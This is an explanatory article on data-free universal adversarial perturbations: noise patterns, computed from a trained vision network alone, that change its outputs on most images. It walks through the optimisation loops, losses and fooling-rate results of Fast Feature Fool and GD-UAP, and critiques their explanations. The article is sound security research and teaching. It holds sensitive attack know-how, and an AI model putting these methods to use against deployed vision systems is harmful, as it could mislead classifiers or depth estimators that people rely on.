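# Data-free universal adversarial perturbations across datasets and vision tasks

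## What is a universal perturbation, and what does "data-free" mean?

In computer vision, a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is a fixed pattern of faint noise that changes a model's output on most images when added to them. An attacker computes a data-free UAP from a trained network without using the network's training images. Researchers described UAPs in 2016 and the first data-free method in 2017. Most of the work concerns networks that classify photographs, but some concerns networks that label every pixel of a scene or estimate how far away things are.

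Universal perturbations are one way to make adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to make a model err, although to a human it still resembles a valid input. The adversarial perturbation is the difference between that input and the clean one. In a well-known case, the network GoogLeNet labels a photograph of a panda correctly, but labels it a gibbon with high confidence after a little noise is added. That noise is made for one photograph, so the attacker has to compute new noise for the next one, using the network's internals. A universal perturbation is computed once, in advance, and the attacker then only has to add it to each photograph.

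Write $f(x)$ for the label that a classifier gives to an image $x$, and $\delta$ for the perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single $\delta$ that satisfies two conditions over a distribution $\mathcal{X}$ of natural images:

$$\|\delta\|_p \le \xi \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{P}_{x \sim \mathcal{X}}\big(f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)\big) \ge \tau$$

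Here $\xi$ caps the size of the noise and $\tau$ is the share of images the attacker wants to affect. *CaptionFool* (2026), a paper on attacks against image-captioning models, still uses nearly the same definition.

The cap $\xi$ is the perturbation budget. Most papers measure it by the maximum norm ($p = \infty$), the largest change to any one pixel value, and set it to 10 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, the first data-free method, put this at less than 8% of the data range because they counted the full width from −10 to +10, which is 20 out of 255. Any single value changes by at most 4%. The value 10 is a convention that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose so that the noise would be almost invisible. *LAMP* (2026), an attack on models that take several images at once, uses 12. Fooling rates at different budgets are not comparable.

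The fooling rate is the share of test images whose predicted label changes when the attacker adds the perturbation. It does not depend on the true label, so an image the network already misclassified counts as fooled if its predicted label changes. Even random noise gives a fooling rate above zero. In *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018) added random noise within the budget of 10 to the inputs of six classifiers, and between 8.4% and 12.9% of the predicted labels changed.

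Nearly all of these classifiers are convolutional neural networks. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over its input, and each filter returns a large number where the patch beneath it matches the filter's pattern. A unit called a ReLU then sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, which have no upper limit because the ReLU doesn't cap them. The next layer takes these activations as input, so later layers respond to more complicated patterns, and a last stage turns the result into a score for each label. Most data-free methods push activations far above their usual level. A network's architecture is its arrangement of layers; recurring examples are CaffeNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet. Training the same architecture on different photographs can produce different networks.

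Four image datasets also recur. ILSVRC, the ImageNet competition dataset, contains photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers usually measure fooling rates on its 50,000 validation images. Places-205 contains scenes instead of objects, in 205 categories. Pascal VOC is used here for semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel to one of 20 object categories or to the background. KITTI contains street scenes recorded from a car with paired cameras, and researchers use it to train networks to estimate depth.

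The surrogate is the network on which the attacker computes the perturbation, and the target is the network that receives it. The attack is white-box if these are the same network and black-box if they differ. A black-box attack depends on transfer, meaning that the perturbation still works, unchanged, on a network for which it was not computed. Definitions of "black-box" vary. Wiyatno and colleagues reserve the term for an attacker who can only observe the target's outputs, and Vassilev, in a presentation for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, places a gray-box category between white-box and black-box. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack*, objected that the universal attacks of their day all began from a surrogate, and built one that only queries the target for labels. For Mopuri and colleagues, a black-box attacker must use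 a different network and also lack a large set of the target's training data. In their black-box tests on classifiers, however, the surrogate and the target had both been trained on ILSVRC, so the attacker had no training images but did have a network trained on the same dataset as the target.

### The original method and its need for images

The method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues starts with a blank perturbation and goes through a set of training images one at a time. If the current perturbation already changes the label the network gives an image, the algorithm skips that image. Otherwise, it uses DeepFool, an earlier attack on single images, to compute the smallest extra change that would move the perturbed image across the network's decision boundary, the border between regions of image space with different labels. It adds this change to the perturbation, cuts the sum back to the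 budget, and moves on to the next image. It makes several passes over the set and stops once the fooling rate on those images exceeds a chosen target.

With 10,000 training images, ten for each class on average, this produced perturbations that changed the label on 77.8% of the ILSVRC validation images for the network VGG-19, 84.0% for ResNet-152 and 93.7% for VGG-F. The validation images were not used to compute the perturbations, and the rates on them were close to those on the training images. A network can have more than one universal perturbation. When the researchers shuffled the order of the training images, they got a different but visibly related pattern each time.

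With 500 images, the method fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation set. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues thought this remarkable, since 500 images is less than one per class. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in their survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, put the number needed for a 50% fooling rate at around 2,000. Mopuri and Garg saw the dependence on data as a weakness. They ran the method with 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 10,000 training images against three ILSVRC networks, and the fooling rate rose with the number of images on every network. Both readings are fair. A few hundred images give a fooling rate well above that of random noise, but the 78.9% rate on GoogLeNet used 10,000 images, and that many may be hard to get from a company's private training set. The computation was also slow, taking almost four hours on GoogLeNet with 10,000 images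 when Mopuri and Garg timed it.

The kind of image matters at least as much as the number. Mopuri and Garg used the original method with Places-205 photographs to attack networks trained on ILSVRC. The fooling rate was 73.1% on CaffeNet and 28.2% on GoogLeNet, compared with the 93.3% and 78.9% that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had reached with ILSVRC images. When Mopuri and Garg used ILSVRC images to attack networks trained on Places-205, the rates were 77.2% on CaffeNet and 52.5% on GoogLeNet. These experiments cover two architectures, and Mopuri and Garg were promoting a rival method, so the size of the drop is less certain than its direction. The direction makes sense because the algorithm looks for changes that move particular images across particular boundaries, and images of scenes lie in different parts of the input space from images of objects.

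### What the attacker holds

Attackers can be ranked by what they have access to. The weakest has nothing and can only add random noise, which changes 10.3% of labels on GoogLeNet. Next is an attacker with a trained network, then one who also knows the mean and range of the pixel values in its training data, then one with unrelated images, and finally one with images from the distribution the target was trained on. Mopuri and colleagues tested attacks at most of these levels on GoogLeNet, using both their own method, which drives up activations, and the original one.

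| What the attacker holds | Activation method, fooling rate | Original method, fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| A trained network | 58.6% | does not converge |
| The network, plus the mean and range of its data | 71.4% | 10.6% |
| The network, plus unrelated images (Places-205) | no separate run | 28.2% |
| The network, plus images from its training distribution | 83.5% | 78.9% |

The last figure for the original method comes from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. The others are white-box results on the ILSVRC validation set. To supply the mean and range of the data, Mopuri and colleagues fed the network random noise with the same mean as the training data and 99.9% of its values between 0 and 255. The original method gained almost nothing from this noise and did no better than an attacker with no network. This is expected because the method works by flipping the labels of images, whereas an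 objective that only rewards large activations can start from any input.

The label "data-free" best fits attacks that use little or no information about the training data, but in practice researchers also apply it to attacks that use more. Mopuri and colleagues describe the version of their attack that uses the mean and range of the inputs as "still being data-free", although the mean is a statistic of the training set. This matters little, because anyone who runs a published network normally needs that mean to prepare the inputs. They also use 1,000 real photographs from an unrelated dataset to decide when to stop the optimisation: Pascal VOC images when the target was trained on ILSVRC, ILSVRC images when it was trained on Pascal VOC, and Places-205 images for KITTI. These photographs are data, even though they are not part of the objective, but using them hardly weakens the threat because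 most attackers could find 1,000 unrelated photographs in an afternoon.

Other papers define "data-free" differently. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) applies the term to any method that doesn't use the original training set, so it includes one that computes its perturbation on real photographs from another dataset, COCO. Artificial images are an option between noise and photographs. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) describes a method that uses random jigsaw patterns, which are smooth in places and mixed in frequency to mimic natural pictures. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) instead uses the term "data-independent" for attacks that do not rely on any specific dataset.

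Lee, Song and Son (2025) give the strictest recent definition of "data-free" in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, ruling out any prior knowledge of the target's dataset and starting from random noise alone. However, they chose the method's settings on the ImageNet training set, which is the target's dataset. They report that performance stays stable over most values of those settings, so the data leak is probably minor, but an attacker without such images could not have tuned the method that way.

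In nearly all of this work, "data-free" means that the attacker computes the perturbation without images from the target's training distribution. The attacker still needs a trained network, whose weights were learned from the data the attacker is supposed to lack.

### What "across datasets and tasks" can mean

Papers on data-free perturbations often claim that the perturbations work across datasets and tasks. This can mean three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

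Mopuri and colleagues call their objective generalizable in the sense that the same procedure succeeds when the attacker runs it afresh on each new model, which is re-crafting. They ran it on classifiers, four segmentation networks and two depth-estimation networks, and obtained a new perturbation from each. The attacker therefore needs white-box access to at least one network for every task. In their overview of the method, they say only that the perturbations transfer to "other models trained to perform the same underlying task".

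"Universal" can also mean that one perturbation, unchanged, fools a model trained on different data. Mopuri and Garg tested this by computing perturbations on ILSVRC networks and adding them to the inputs of the same architectures trained on Places-205. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had called their perturbations "doubly universal" because each one worked on many images and, to some extent, on several architectures. Mopuri and Garg called theirs "triply universal" because they also worked on networks trained on a different dataset.

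Re-crafting and transfer are easy to confuse in the published tables. Mopuri and colleagues compare their method with the original one under the heading "Places-205 → ILSVRC", and report 87.0% for their own perturbation on CaffeNet. That figure is the white-box rate of a perturbation computed on the ILSVRC network itself, and it appears again as such in their main results. The arrow refers only to the photographs used by the original method, not to the transfer of a perturbation from a Places-205 network to an ILSVRC one.

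The most ambitious claim is that one perturbation, unchanged, fools a model built for another task, so that noise computed on a classifier also spoils a segmentation map or a depth estimate. An attacker who could do this would need no model for the target's task. Summaries of the field tend to imply this claim without stating it. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that later research "extended" universal perturbations to object detection and segmentation, and concludes that universality is a fundamental property of adversarial examples. For segmentation, the extension described in the survey by Zhang and colleagues consisted of new attack methods designed for segmentation networks. These methods re-craft the perturbation with a new objective, which leaves open whether noise made on a classifier affects a segmentation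 network.

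## How is a perturbation built by over-driving activations, without images?

An attacker without photographs has no labels to flip, so Fast Feature Fool (Mopuri and Garg) optimises the network's activations instead. It feeds the perturbation to the trained network as though it were an image and adjusts it to make the layers respond more strongly. A year later, Mopuri and colleagues published GD-UAP, which uses the same procedure but measures the response differently and handles the pixel limit better. GD-UAP can also use rough knowledge of what a normal input looks like. The procedure does not explain why a perturbation that strongly activates a network by itself also changes the labels of photographs.

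### The loop

Both methods repeat the same few operations:

1. Draw every value of the perturbation $\delta$ at random between −10 and 10, all values being equally likely.
2. Feed $\delta$ alone to the network and record the activations of the chosen layers.
3. Combine those activations into a single number, the loss, which falls as the activations rise.
4. Compute the gradient, which gives the change in the loss for a slight change in each value of $\delta$, and move every value a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
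5. Set any value above 10 back to 10 and any value below −10 back to −10, then return to step 2.

This computation is almost the same as training a network, except that it changes $\delta$ instead of the network's weights, which stay frozen. Step 5, called clipping, keeps the perturbation within the budget.

In step 4, both methods use Adam, a standard optimiser, with a learning rate of 0.1. Adam divides each value's step by the recent size of its gradient, so a value whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by roughly 0.1 per step, regardless of the gradient's size. Such a value needs about 100 steps to get from 0 to the limit of 10.

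Mopuri and Garg also tried replacing the random start with a perturbation computed on VGG-F, a small network, and continuing the optimisation on three larger ones. This raised the fooling rates on those networks by 2.25 to 2.49 percentage points, to 58.93% on GoogLeNet, 49.47% on VGG-16 and 45.87% on VGG-19. Such small gains suggest that the starting point isn't what limits the method.

### The two losses

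In Fast Feature Fool, the strength of a layer is its mean activation:

$$\text{Loss}(\delta) = -\log\left(\prod_{i=1}^{K} \bar{l}_i(\delta)\right) \qquad \text{with } \|\delta\|_\infty < \xi$$

Here $\bar{l}_i(\delta)$ is the average of all the activations in layer $i$, after the ReLU, when $\delta$ is the input. $K$ is the number of layers in the loss and $\xi$ is the budget of 10. GD-UAP replaces the average with the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared activations:

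$$\text{Loss}(\delta) = -\log\left(\prod_{i=1}^{K} \|l_i(\delta)\|_2\right) \qquad \text{with } \|\delta\|_\infty < \xi$$

Lee and colleagues write this second loss as a sum of logarithms over the layers, which is equivalent because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

Fast Feature Fool and GD-UAP use similar losses. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so a layer's average activation is the sum of its activations' absolute values divided by the number of units. Because the loss takes a logarithm, this division only adds a constant and doesn't affect the gradient. Fast Feature Fool therefore raises the sum of absolute activations, while GD-UAP raises the square root of the sum of squared activations.

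For the same average activation, GD-UAP's loss, which uses the L2 norm, is lower when a few units fire very hard than when many fire moderately. The mean-activation loss is the same in both cases. In a layer with two units, for example, activations of 1 and 1 have the same average as activations of 2 and 0, but the L2 norm is 1.41 for the first pair and 2 for the second.

Mopuri and colleagues compared the L2 norm with the mean activation in the same optimisation, adding the perturbation to real ILSVRC images at each step. The L2 norm gave a higher fooling rate on VGG-16 (77.77% against 72.68%), CaffeNet (91.54% against 88.35%) and ResNet-152 (66.68% against 65.43%). The average gain was about three percentage points.

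Without images, GD-UAP did better than Fast Feature Fool by two to four points on CaffeNet, VGG-F and GoogLeNet, but worse by two to three points on VGG-16 and VGG-19. The two methods also handle the pixel limit differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the norm.

### Why the layers are multiplied

Both losses multiply the layers' activation strengths together. Mopuri and Garg report that adding them instead produced weaker perturbations, as do Mopuri and colleagues.

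To see why this is plausible, suppose that a network has two layers, with strengths 10 and 0.5. Raising the first from 10 to 11 adds $\ln(11/10) = 0.095$ to the logarithm of the product. Doubling the second from 0.5 to 1 adds $\ln 2 = 0.693$, about seven times as much. In a plain sum, the first change adds 1 and the second only 0.5, so an optimiser working on the sum would use most of its small pixel budget on whichever layer already produces the largest numbers.

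The gradient has the same property. Writing $a_i$ for the strength of layer $i$,

$$\nabla_\delta \log \prod_{i=1}^{K} a_i = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{1}{a_i}\, \nabla_\delta\, a_i$$

so each layer's contribution is divided by the layer's present strength. The layer of strength 0.5 has a weight of 2 and the layer of strength 10 has a weight of 0.1. What counts is percentage growth, which makes layers with very different scales comparable.

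The product discourages neglecting a weak layer but doesn't force activations to rise at all layers, although Mopuri and Garg describe it as a constraint that does. If the first layer in the example goes from 10 to 30 while the second falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the product still rises from 5 to 12 and the loss improves.

Summing logarithms also keeps the result at an ordinary size. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers, and the product of their strengths can be enormous or close to zero.

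Both methods include the convolutional layers in the product and leave out the fully connected layers at the end of the network, which combine the extracted features into scores for the labels. Mopuri and colleagues found this more effective than using every layer.

For networks made of blocks, the loss includes only the output of each block and any convolutional layer outside the blocks. GoogLeNet's inception blocks run several convolutions side by side and join the results, so raising the joined output already raises the activations of the convolutions that feed it. ResNet's residual blocks add their input back to their output, and the loss again includes the last layer of each block. Including all the layers inside the blocks gave perturbations of similar strength but took more computation.

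Every chosen layer counts equally in both methods. Later methods change this, mostly by dropping the deeper layers.

### Pixel saturation

The values of $\delta$ soon reach the limit of 10 or −10, and from then on most of the computation is wasted. If the gradient still pushes a value up after it has reached 10, for example, the next step moves it to 10.1 and clipping returns it to 10. Once most values are in this state, the optimisation almost stops, even if a different pattern would give a lower loss.

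Both methods address this by halving the whole perturbation, so that every value lies between −5 and 5, and then continuing the optimisation. Halving preserves the sign and relative size of each value, so it keeps the optimised pattern while giving every value room to change again.

Fast Feature Fool halves the perturbation every 300 steps, an interval that Mopuri and Garg chose by trial. Early in the optimisation this is more than enough, since a value needs only about 50 steps to climb from 5 to 10 if its gradient keeps the same sign. Later, as Mopuri and colleagues point out, the perturbation may not fill its budget again within 300 steps, in which case the fixed schedule halves it too early.

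After each step, GD-UAP computes $p$, the share of the perturbation's values that have reached the limit. This share climbs quickly at first and then levels off. When $p$ grows by less than $10^{-5}$ in one step, GD-UAP halves the perturbation. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the number of values at the limit has then grown by at most one. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *TRM-UAP*, and Lee and colleagues later used the same threshold.

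A working implementation of the rule also needs to check that a good share of the values has reached the limit, a condition missing from the written description. Right after a halving, no value is near the limit, so $p$ stays at zero for some dozens of steps and its increase is again below the threshold. Without the check, the rule would halve the perturbation at every step until almost nothing was left.

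### When to stop

The loss has no natural stopping point. Mopuri and Garg call it unbounded, which is true of the formula. Clipping the perturbation does limit the activations of any fixed network, but the attacker doesn't know that limit. A lower loss also doesn't guarantee a higher fooling rate, because the loss is computed without photographs or labels.

Both methods therefore periodically add the current perturbation to 1,000 held-out images and count how many labels change. In GD-UAP, these images are the substitute set, taken from a dataset unrelated to the target's. Mopuri and colleagues run the check every 200 steps if the perturbation has just saturated and every 400 steps otherwise. Waiting for saturation makes sense because a freshly halved perturbation uses only half its budget and would look weaker than it is.

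GD-UAP stops once the fooling rate on the substitute set no longer improves, and returns the best of the recent perturbations. The accompanying explanation makes this intention clear, but the published pseudo-code reverses the condition. It continues the loop only while the latest fooling rate is lower than all of the last few, so a program that followed it exactly would usually stop almost at once. Liu and colleagues give a tidier rule, which counts the checks that fail to produce a new best rate and stops when the count reaches a fixed number, or after 10,000 steps.

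Mopuri and colleagues used the same settings for every network and task, changing only the images in the substitute set, so the attack needs no tuning on the target's images.

### The range prior

In the loop described so far, the network receives only the perturbation, with values between −10 and 10. During an attack, it receives the perturbation added to a photograph with values from 0 to 255. A pattern that produces strong activations alone may produce much weaker ones when added to a photograph whose values can be more than ten times larger.

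Mopuri and colleagues deal with this by adding $\delta$ to random noise on the scale of a photograph. They call the information behind this noise the range prior. The loss becomes

$$\text{Loss}(\delta) = -\sum_{d}\,\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log a_i(d+\delta) \qquad \text{with } \|\delta\|_\infty < \xi$$

where $a_i(d+\delta)$ is the L2 norm of layer $i$'s activations when the network receives $d+\delta$, and each $d$ is an image of Gaussian noise with the mean and range of the training data. If the mean lies in the middle of the scale, keeping 99.9% of the values within it takes a standard deviation of about 39, so a typical noise value differs from the mean by several times the largest change that $\delta$ can make.

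They draw one noise image at twice the size of the network's input and take random crops from it, blurring or rotating some of them. The background varies from step to step, which prevents $\delta$ from becoming a pattern that only works with one sample of noise.

An attacker with training images can use them instead of the noise. The loss keeps the same form, with $x$ in place of $d$, and still takes no account of what the images show. Mopuri and colleagues designed the method for the case without data and included this version to see whether over-firing would benefit from real images. Comparing the two versions shows how much less effective the attack is without images.

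### White-box results on ILSVRC

The table gives the white-box fooling rates, in per cent, on the ILSVRC validation images. The first column is for noise drawn from the same distribution as the random start of the loop, so it shows the fooling rate before any optimisation.

| Network | Random noise | Fast Feature Fool | GD-UAP, no prior | GD-UAP, range prior | GD-UAP, training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
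| CaffeNet | 12.9 | 80.92 | 84.88 | 87.02 | 91.54 |
| VGG-F | 12.62 | 81.59 | 85.96 | 91.81 | 92.64 |
| GoogLeNet | 10.29 | 56.44 | 58.62 | 71.44 | 83.54 |
| VGG-16 | 8.62 | 47.10 | 45.47 | 63.08 | 77.77 |
| VGG-19 | 8.40 | 43.62 | 40.68 | 64.67 | 75.51 |
| ResNet-152 | 8.99 | no figure | 29.78 | 37.3 | 66.68 |

On CaffeNet and VGG-F, which have only a few convolutional layers, a perturbation computed without any information about the data changes about 85% of labels. On ResNet-152 it changes fewer than 30%. Depth probably explains part of this difference, but it can't explain all of it, because GoogLeNet is deeper than VGG-16 and VGG-19 and still easier to fool.

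The range prior raises the fooling rate on every network, by about 12 points on average. The gain is 24 points on VGG-19 but only two on CaffeNet, which had little room to improve. Real images add another 12 points on average. By far the largest gain is on ResNet-152, where the fooling rate rises from 37.3% to 66.68%, so noise with the right mean and range is a poor substitute for photographs on that network. Mopuri and colleagues suggest that real images also supply local patterns, which Gaussian noise lacks.

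With training images, over-firing can compete with the original label-flipping method. Its fooling rate is higher than the one Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported on GoogLeNet, but two points lower on VGG-19 and 17 points lower on ResNet-152. So a good part of its weakness on ResNet-152 comes from the objective rather than the lack of data.

These rates depend heavily on the set-up. Liu and colleagues reimplemented GD-UAP in PyTorch and matched its set-up to that of their own method. They got 90.01% on VGG-16, compared with the 63.08% that Mopuri and colleagues had reported with the range prior. The rate also rose from 64.67% to 87.34% on VGG-19 and from 37.3% to 45.96% on ResNet-152, but it fell from 71.44% to 45.87% on GoogLeNet. On AlexNet, which is nearly the same network as CaffeNet, the rate was 85.24%, close to the original CaffeNet figure.

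Several things changed at once in this re-run, including the software and probably the trained weights, so it is hard to tell which caused the differences. Differences of around 25 points are larger than the average gain from the range prior, and far larger than the gain from replacing the mean activation with the L2 norm. A fooling rate for "GD-UAP on VGG-16" therefore means little without the set-up, and methods can be compared reliably only when one team has run them all under the same conditions.

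Liu and colleagues report an average of 64.65% for GD-UAP over the five networks, but their five individual figures average 70.88%, the value Lee and colleagues report. The wrong average makes GD-UAP look about six points weaker than it was in that test.

### Computing time

Fast Feature Fool was between 50 and 108 times faster than the original method on three networks. Mopuri and Garg timed both methods on an NVIDIA TITAN X graphics card, using 10,000 training images for the original. On VGG-F, Fast Feature Fool took 69 seconds and the original took 3,507. The times were 54 and 3,947 seconds on CaffeNet, and 128 and 13,781 seconds on GoogLeNet.

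Fast Feature Fool is faster because each step sends a single input through the network and back, whereas one pass of the original method can involve thousands of separate DeepFool runs, but its perturbation is weaker.

An attacker computes a universal perturbation only once per network, so an hour of computing is hardly an obstacle to a single attack. Speed matters more to someone recomputing the perturbation for many models, or repeatedly testing a network while developing it. No computing is needed for the networks in the GD-UAP experiments, because Mopuri and colleagues published their perturbations for classification, segmentation and depth estimation, together with the code.

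## Why does it change the output on real images?

A photograph is much stronger than the perturbation added to it and mostly drowns out random noise, but the pattern that GD-UAP optimises without images still changes 45.47% of the labels VGG-16 predicts.

Researchers have offered three explanations. One is that small errors in the early layers grow as they pass through the network. Another is that the perturbation acts like an image itself and influences the output more than the photograph does. The third is that the pattern lies along the directions a layer is most sensitive to. All three can be partly true. Most of the evidence comes from a few networks, especially VGG-16.

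### Errors that grow with depth

On the account of Mopuri and colleagues, the perturbation makes some filters fire where they otherwise wouldn't. The next layer takes these false responses as input and produces more of its own, until the last layer receives features that no longer describe the photograph. To check this on VGG-16, they measured how far the perturbation moves the activations of each layer, relative to their size for the clean photograph:

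$$\frac{\|l_i(x+\delta)-l_i(x)\|_2}{\|l_i(x)\|_2}$$

A ratio of 1 means the change is as large as the clean activations. The ratio rose steadily from the first layers to the last. It was also larger for perturbations computed with the range prior or with training images, and these perturbations fool networks more often.

They then measured the ratio at the input to the classification layer on 1,000 ILSVRC validation images and compared it with the fooling rate on the full validation set.

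| Perturbation for VGG-16 | Relative shift at the input to the last layer | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.0006 | 8.62% |
| GD-UAP, no prior | 0.867 | 45.47% |
| GD-UAP, range prior | 1.142 | 63.08% |
| GD-UAP, training images | 3.169 | 77.77% |

Even without a prior, the perturbation shifts the final features by almost as much as their own size, so the photograph doesn't hide its effect. The fooling rate rises with the shift in every row, but the relation is loose. Going from no prior to the range prior increases the shift by a third and the fooling rate by almost 18 points, whereas going from the range prior to training images nearly triples the shift but adds only 15 points.

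The shift of 0.0006 for random noise looks odd. It means that the features moved by 0.06% of their size, which seems too small to flip one label in twelve. The number may be a mistake or in a different unit. Without it, the correlation is based on three perturbations, all made by the same method for the same network.

The direction of the shift must matter as well as its size, and the relative shift doesn't capture direction. If a perturbation exactly doubled every feature entering the last layer, the relative shift would be 1, which is more than GD-UAP achieves without a prior. But the last layer computes weighted sums of the features, so every score would roughly double and the predicted label would stay the same.

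Mopuri and colleagues conclude that the correlation explains why their method works across several vision tasks, but one classifier is weak support for such a broad claim. ResNet-152 would have been a useful second case, because GD-UAP without a prior fools it less than 30% of the time. If their explanation is right, the shift should be much smaller there.

### Why the two responses don't simply add up

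The puzzle would disappear if a network's response to a perturbed photograph were the sum of its responses to the two parts:

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + f(\delta)$$

Here $f$ is the output of the last convolutional layer. If this relation held, any increase in $f(\delta)$, which an attacker can measure without images, would carry over in full to the output on every photograph.

Mopuri and colleagues tested on VGG-16 whether the responses to an image and a perturbation add up. While optimising a perturbation without a prior, they compared the size of the change on real photographs, $\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2$, with the size of the response to the perturbation alone, $\|f(\delta)\|_2$. The two would be about equal if the responses added up, but they were not.

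A ReLU unit that subtracts 5 from its input before setting negative values to zero shows how this can happen. If the photograph contributes 20 to the input and the perturbation 10, the unit outputs 15 for the photograph alone, 5 for the perturbation alone and 25 for both. The perturbation adds 10 to the photograph's output, twice what it produces alone. If the photograph contributes −20 instead, the output is zero with or without the perturbation. How much the perturbation changes the output therefore depends on which units the photograph activates.

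They make a weaker claim instead, that the two quantities are strongly correlated, so raising the response to the perturbation alone also tends to raise the change on photographs. They show this in a plot and give no coefficient. The points come from successive moments of an optimisation, just before the perturbation saturated. Both quantities probably rise as the optimisation goes on, which would be enough to make them correlate. A better test would compare many separately computed perturbations and check whether those with the larger $\|f(\delta)\|_2$ also cause the larger change. GD-UAP's stopping rule suggests that the correlation is not very strong, since the method has to count changed labels on real photographs to know when to stop.

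They describe the result as a failure of local linearity, which is a little misleading. Local linearity concerns small changes around one photograph. A network can respond almost linearly near every photograph and still fail this test, because its slopes near a photograph differ from its slopes near a blank input. The experiment rules out simple addition, but not an explanation based on the slopes at real photographs.

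### The perturbation as an image of its own

The accumulation account does not explain which wrong label the network gives. A universal perturbation often makes the network give most photographs the same wrong label, or one of a few, although the attacker never chose a target. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed this with their original method and guessed that these dominant labels occupy large regions of the image space. They attributed universal perturbations to correlations between the decision boundaries around different images, which let one direction cross many of them.

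In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack* (2021), Zhang, Benz and colleagues disputed the idea that a label dominates because its region of image space is large. They attacked VGG-16 with a perturbation that had a fooling rate of 97.4%, and the network labelled 90.1% of all the perturbed images "brain coral". If region size were the reason, brain coral would have to take up far more of the image space than the other 999 classes combined, and other disturbances should often produce that label too. Random noise strong enough to change 42.7% of labels sent only 0.1% of the images to brain coral, the rate expected by chance for one class in a thousand. They also computed perturbations from photographs of a single class. The dominant label changed when they changed the class, and mostly stayed the same when they repeated the run with the same class.

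This argument works against a strict version of the hypothesis, in which region size is the only cause and each label's share is proportional to its region's size. Zhang and colleagues say they added those assumptions themselves. The argument doesn't rule out a milder version, in which some labels are easier to reach from many directions.

Their explanation is that the perturbation dominates the network's response. They fed the perturbation alone to VGG-16 and ranked the labels by score. This ranking almost exactly matched the one they got by averaging the scores over all the perturbed photographs. Part of this match is unsurprising, because averaging over 50,000 photographs cancels most of their individual differences and leaves the perturbation they share. The proportion of photographs labelled brain coral is stronger evidence, since it counts individual images.

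For 100 random photographs, researchers compared each layer's response to the perturbed photograph with its responses to the photograph alone and to the perturbation alone. They used cosine similarity, which is near 1 when two sets of activations have the same proportions. In the first few layers, the response to the perturbed photograph was closer to the response to the photograph alone. In most later layers, especially the deepest, it was closer to the response to the perturbation alone. As the optimisation went on, the final scores for the perturbed photographs grew more similar to those for the perturbation alone, and the fooling rate rose with this similarity.

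Zhang and colleagues also optimised a perturbation directly for dominance, by maximising the similarity between the scores for the perturbed photograph and those for the perturbation alone. This is closer to a causal test than anything in the GD-UAP analysis. The perturbation fooled VGG-16 on 94.6% of images, compared with 97.4% for their usual objective, which only pushes the scores away from those of the clean photograph. The gap was wider on ResNet-152, at 80.2% against 90.2%. So dominance is enough to fool a network most of the time, but optimising for it directly works less well than the usual objective.

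Zhang and colleagues computed several perturbations for VGG-16 in separate runs and examined the resistant photographs, those that kept their label. Two of these perturbations left the labels of 1,282 and 1,307 of the 50,000 photographs unchanged. The two groups shared 1,028 photographs, compared with about 34 expected by chance. The pattern also held across networks. VGG-16 and ResNet-152, each attacked with its own perturbation, had 1,035 resistant photographs in common, compared with about 130 expected by chance. The resistant photographs tended to contain more edges, contrast and repeated patterns. This fits the idea that the photograph and the perturbation compete to determine the output, so a photograph that activates the network strongly can keep its label.

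It is less clear how far this applies to data-free perturbations, because the 97.4% figure is for a perturbation computed on ImageNet training images. For GD-UAP, Zhang and colleagues report broadly similar behaviour, but the perturbation dominates less, particularly in the last few layers. They suggest this is because GD-UAP's objective is spread over all the layers.

### Which labels win, and what the perturbation looks like to the network

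Liu and colleagues studied dominance in perturbations made without images. They used TRM-UAP, an activation-based method, to compute two perturbations for VGG-16, one from the first 80% of the convolutional layers and one from the last 20%.

When the network was shown only the perturbation from the shallow layers, its top label was "theater curtain". This was also the most common label among the perturbed photographs, covering roughly 35,000 of the 50,000, judging by Liu and colleagues' chart. The top label for the perturbation from the deep layers was "obelisk", but the most common label among the photographs perturbed with it was "brass", with about half as many images. Liu and colleagues conclude that label domination had disappeared.

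Their own lists don't quite support this. The two top labels no longer matched, but five of the ten most common labels for the photographs (brass, jigsaw puzzle, obelisk, mosque and dome) were also among the ten highest-scoring labels for the deep-layer perturbation alone, and obelisk was third. For the shallow-layer perturbation, only three labels appeared in both lists. So the deep-layer perturbation still steered photographs towards labels it resembled, but spread them over more labels. This is one pair of perturbations on one network, so it can't show how general the difference is.

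A perturbation also seems to contain many kinds of content in different places, as a photograph does, so it is not quite a single strong image. Lee and colleagues inferred this after giving DenseNet-121 a perturbation computed on that network, first whole and then in pieces cut out and enlarged to full size. The network labelled the whole pattern "safe", but labelled pieces of it "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". They use such pieces as training material for their own method.

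These are illustrations, without counts. Enlarging a piece changes the scale of its texture, which alone could change the label. The perturbation also came from step 900 of a run that can last 10,000 steps, and they observe that patterns are more varied early on. Still, the example makes dominance easier to understand. If different parts of the pattern suggest different objects, the label for the whole depends on how those parts combine, and adding a photograph can change the label when the result is close.

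### The directions a layer is most sensitive to

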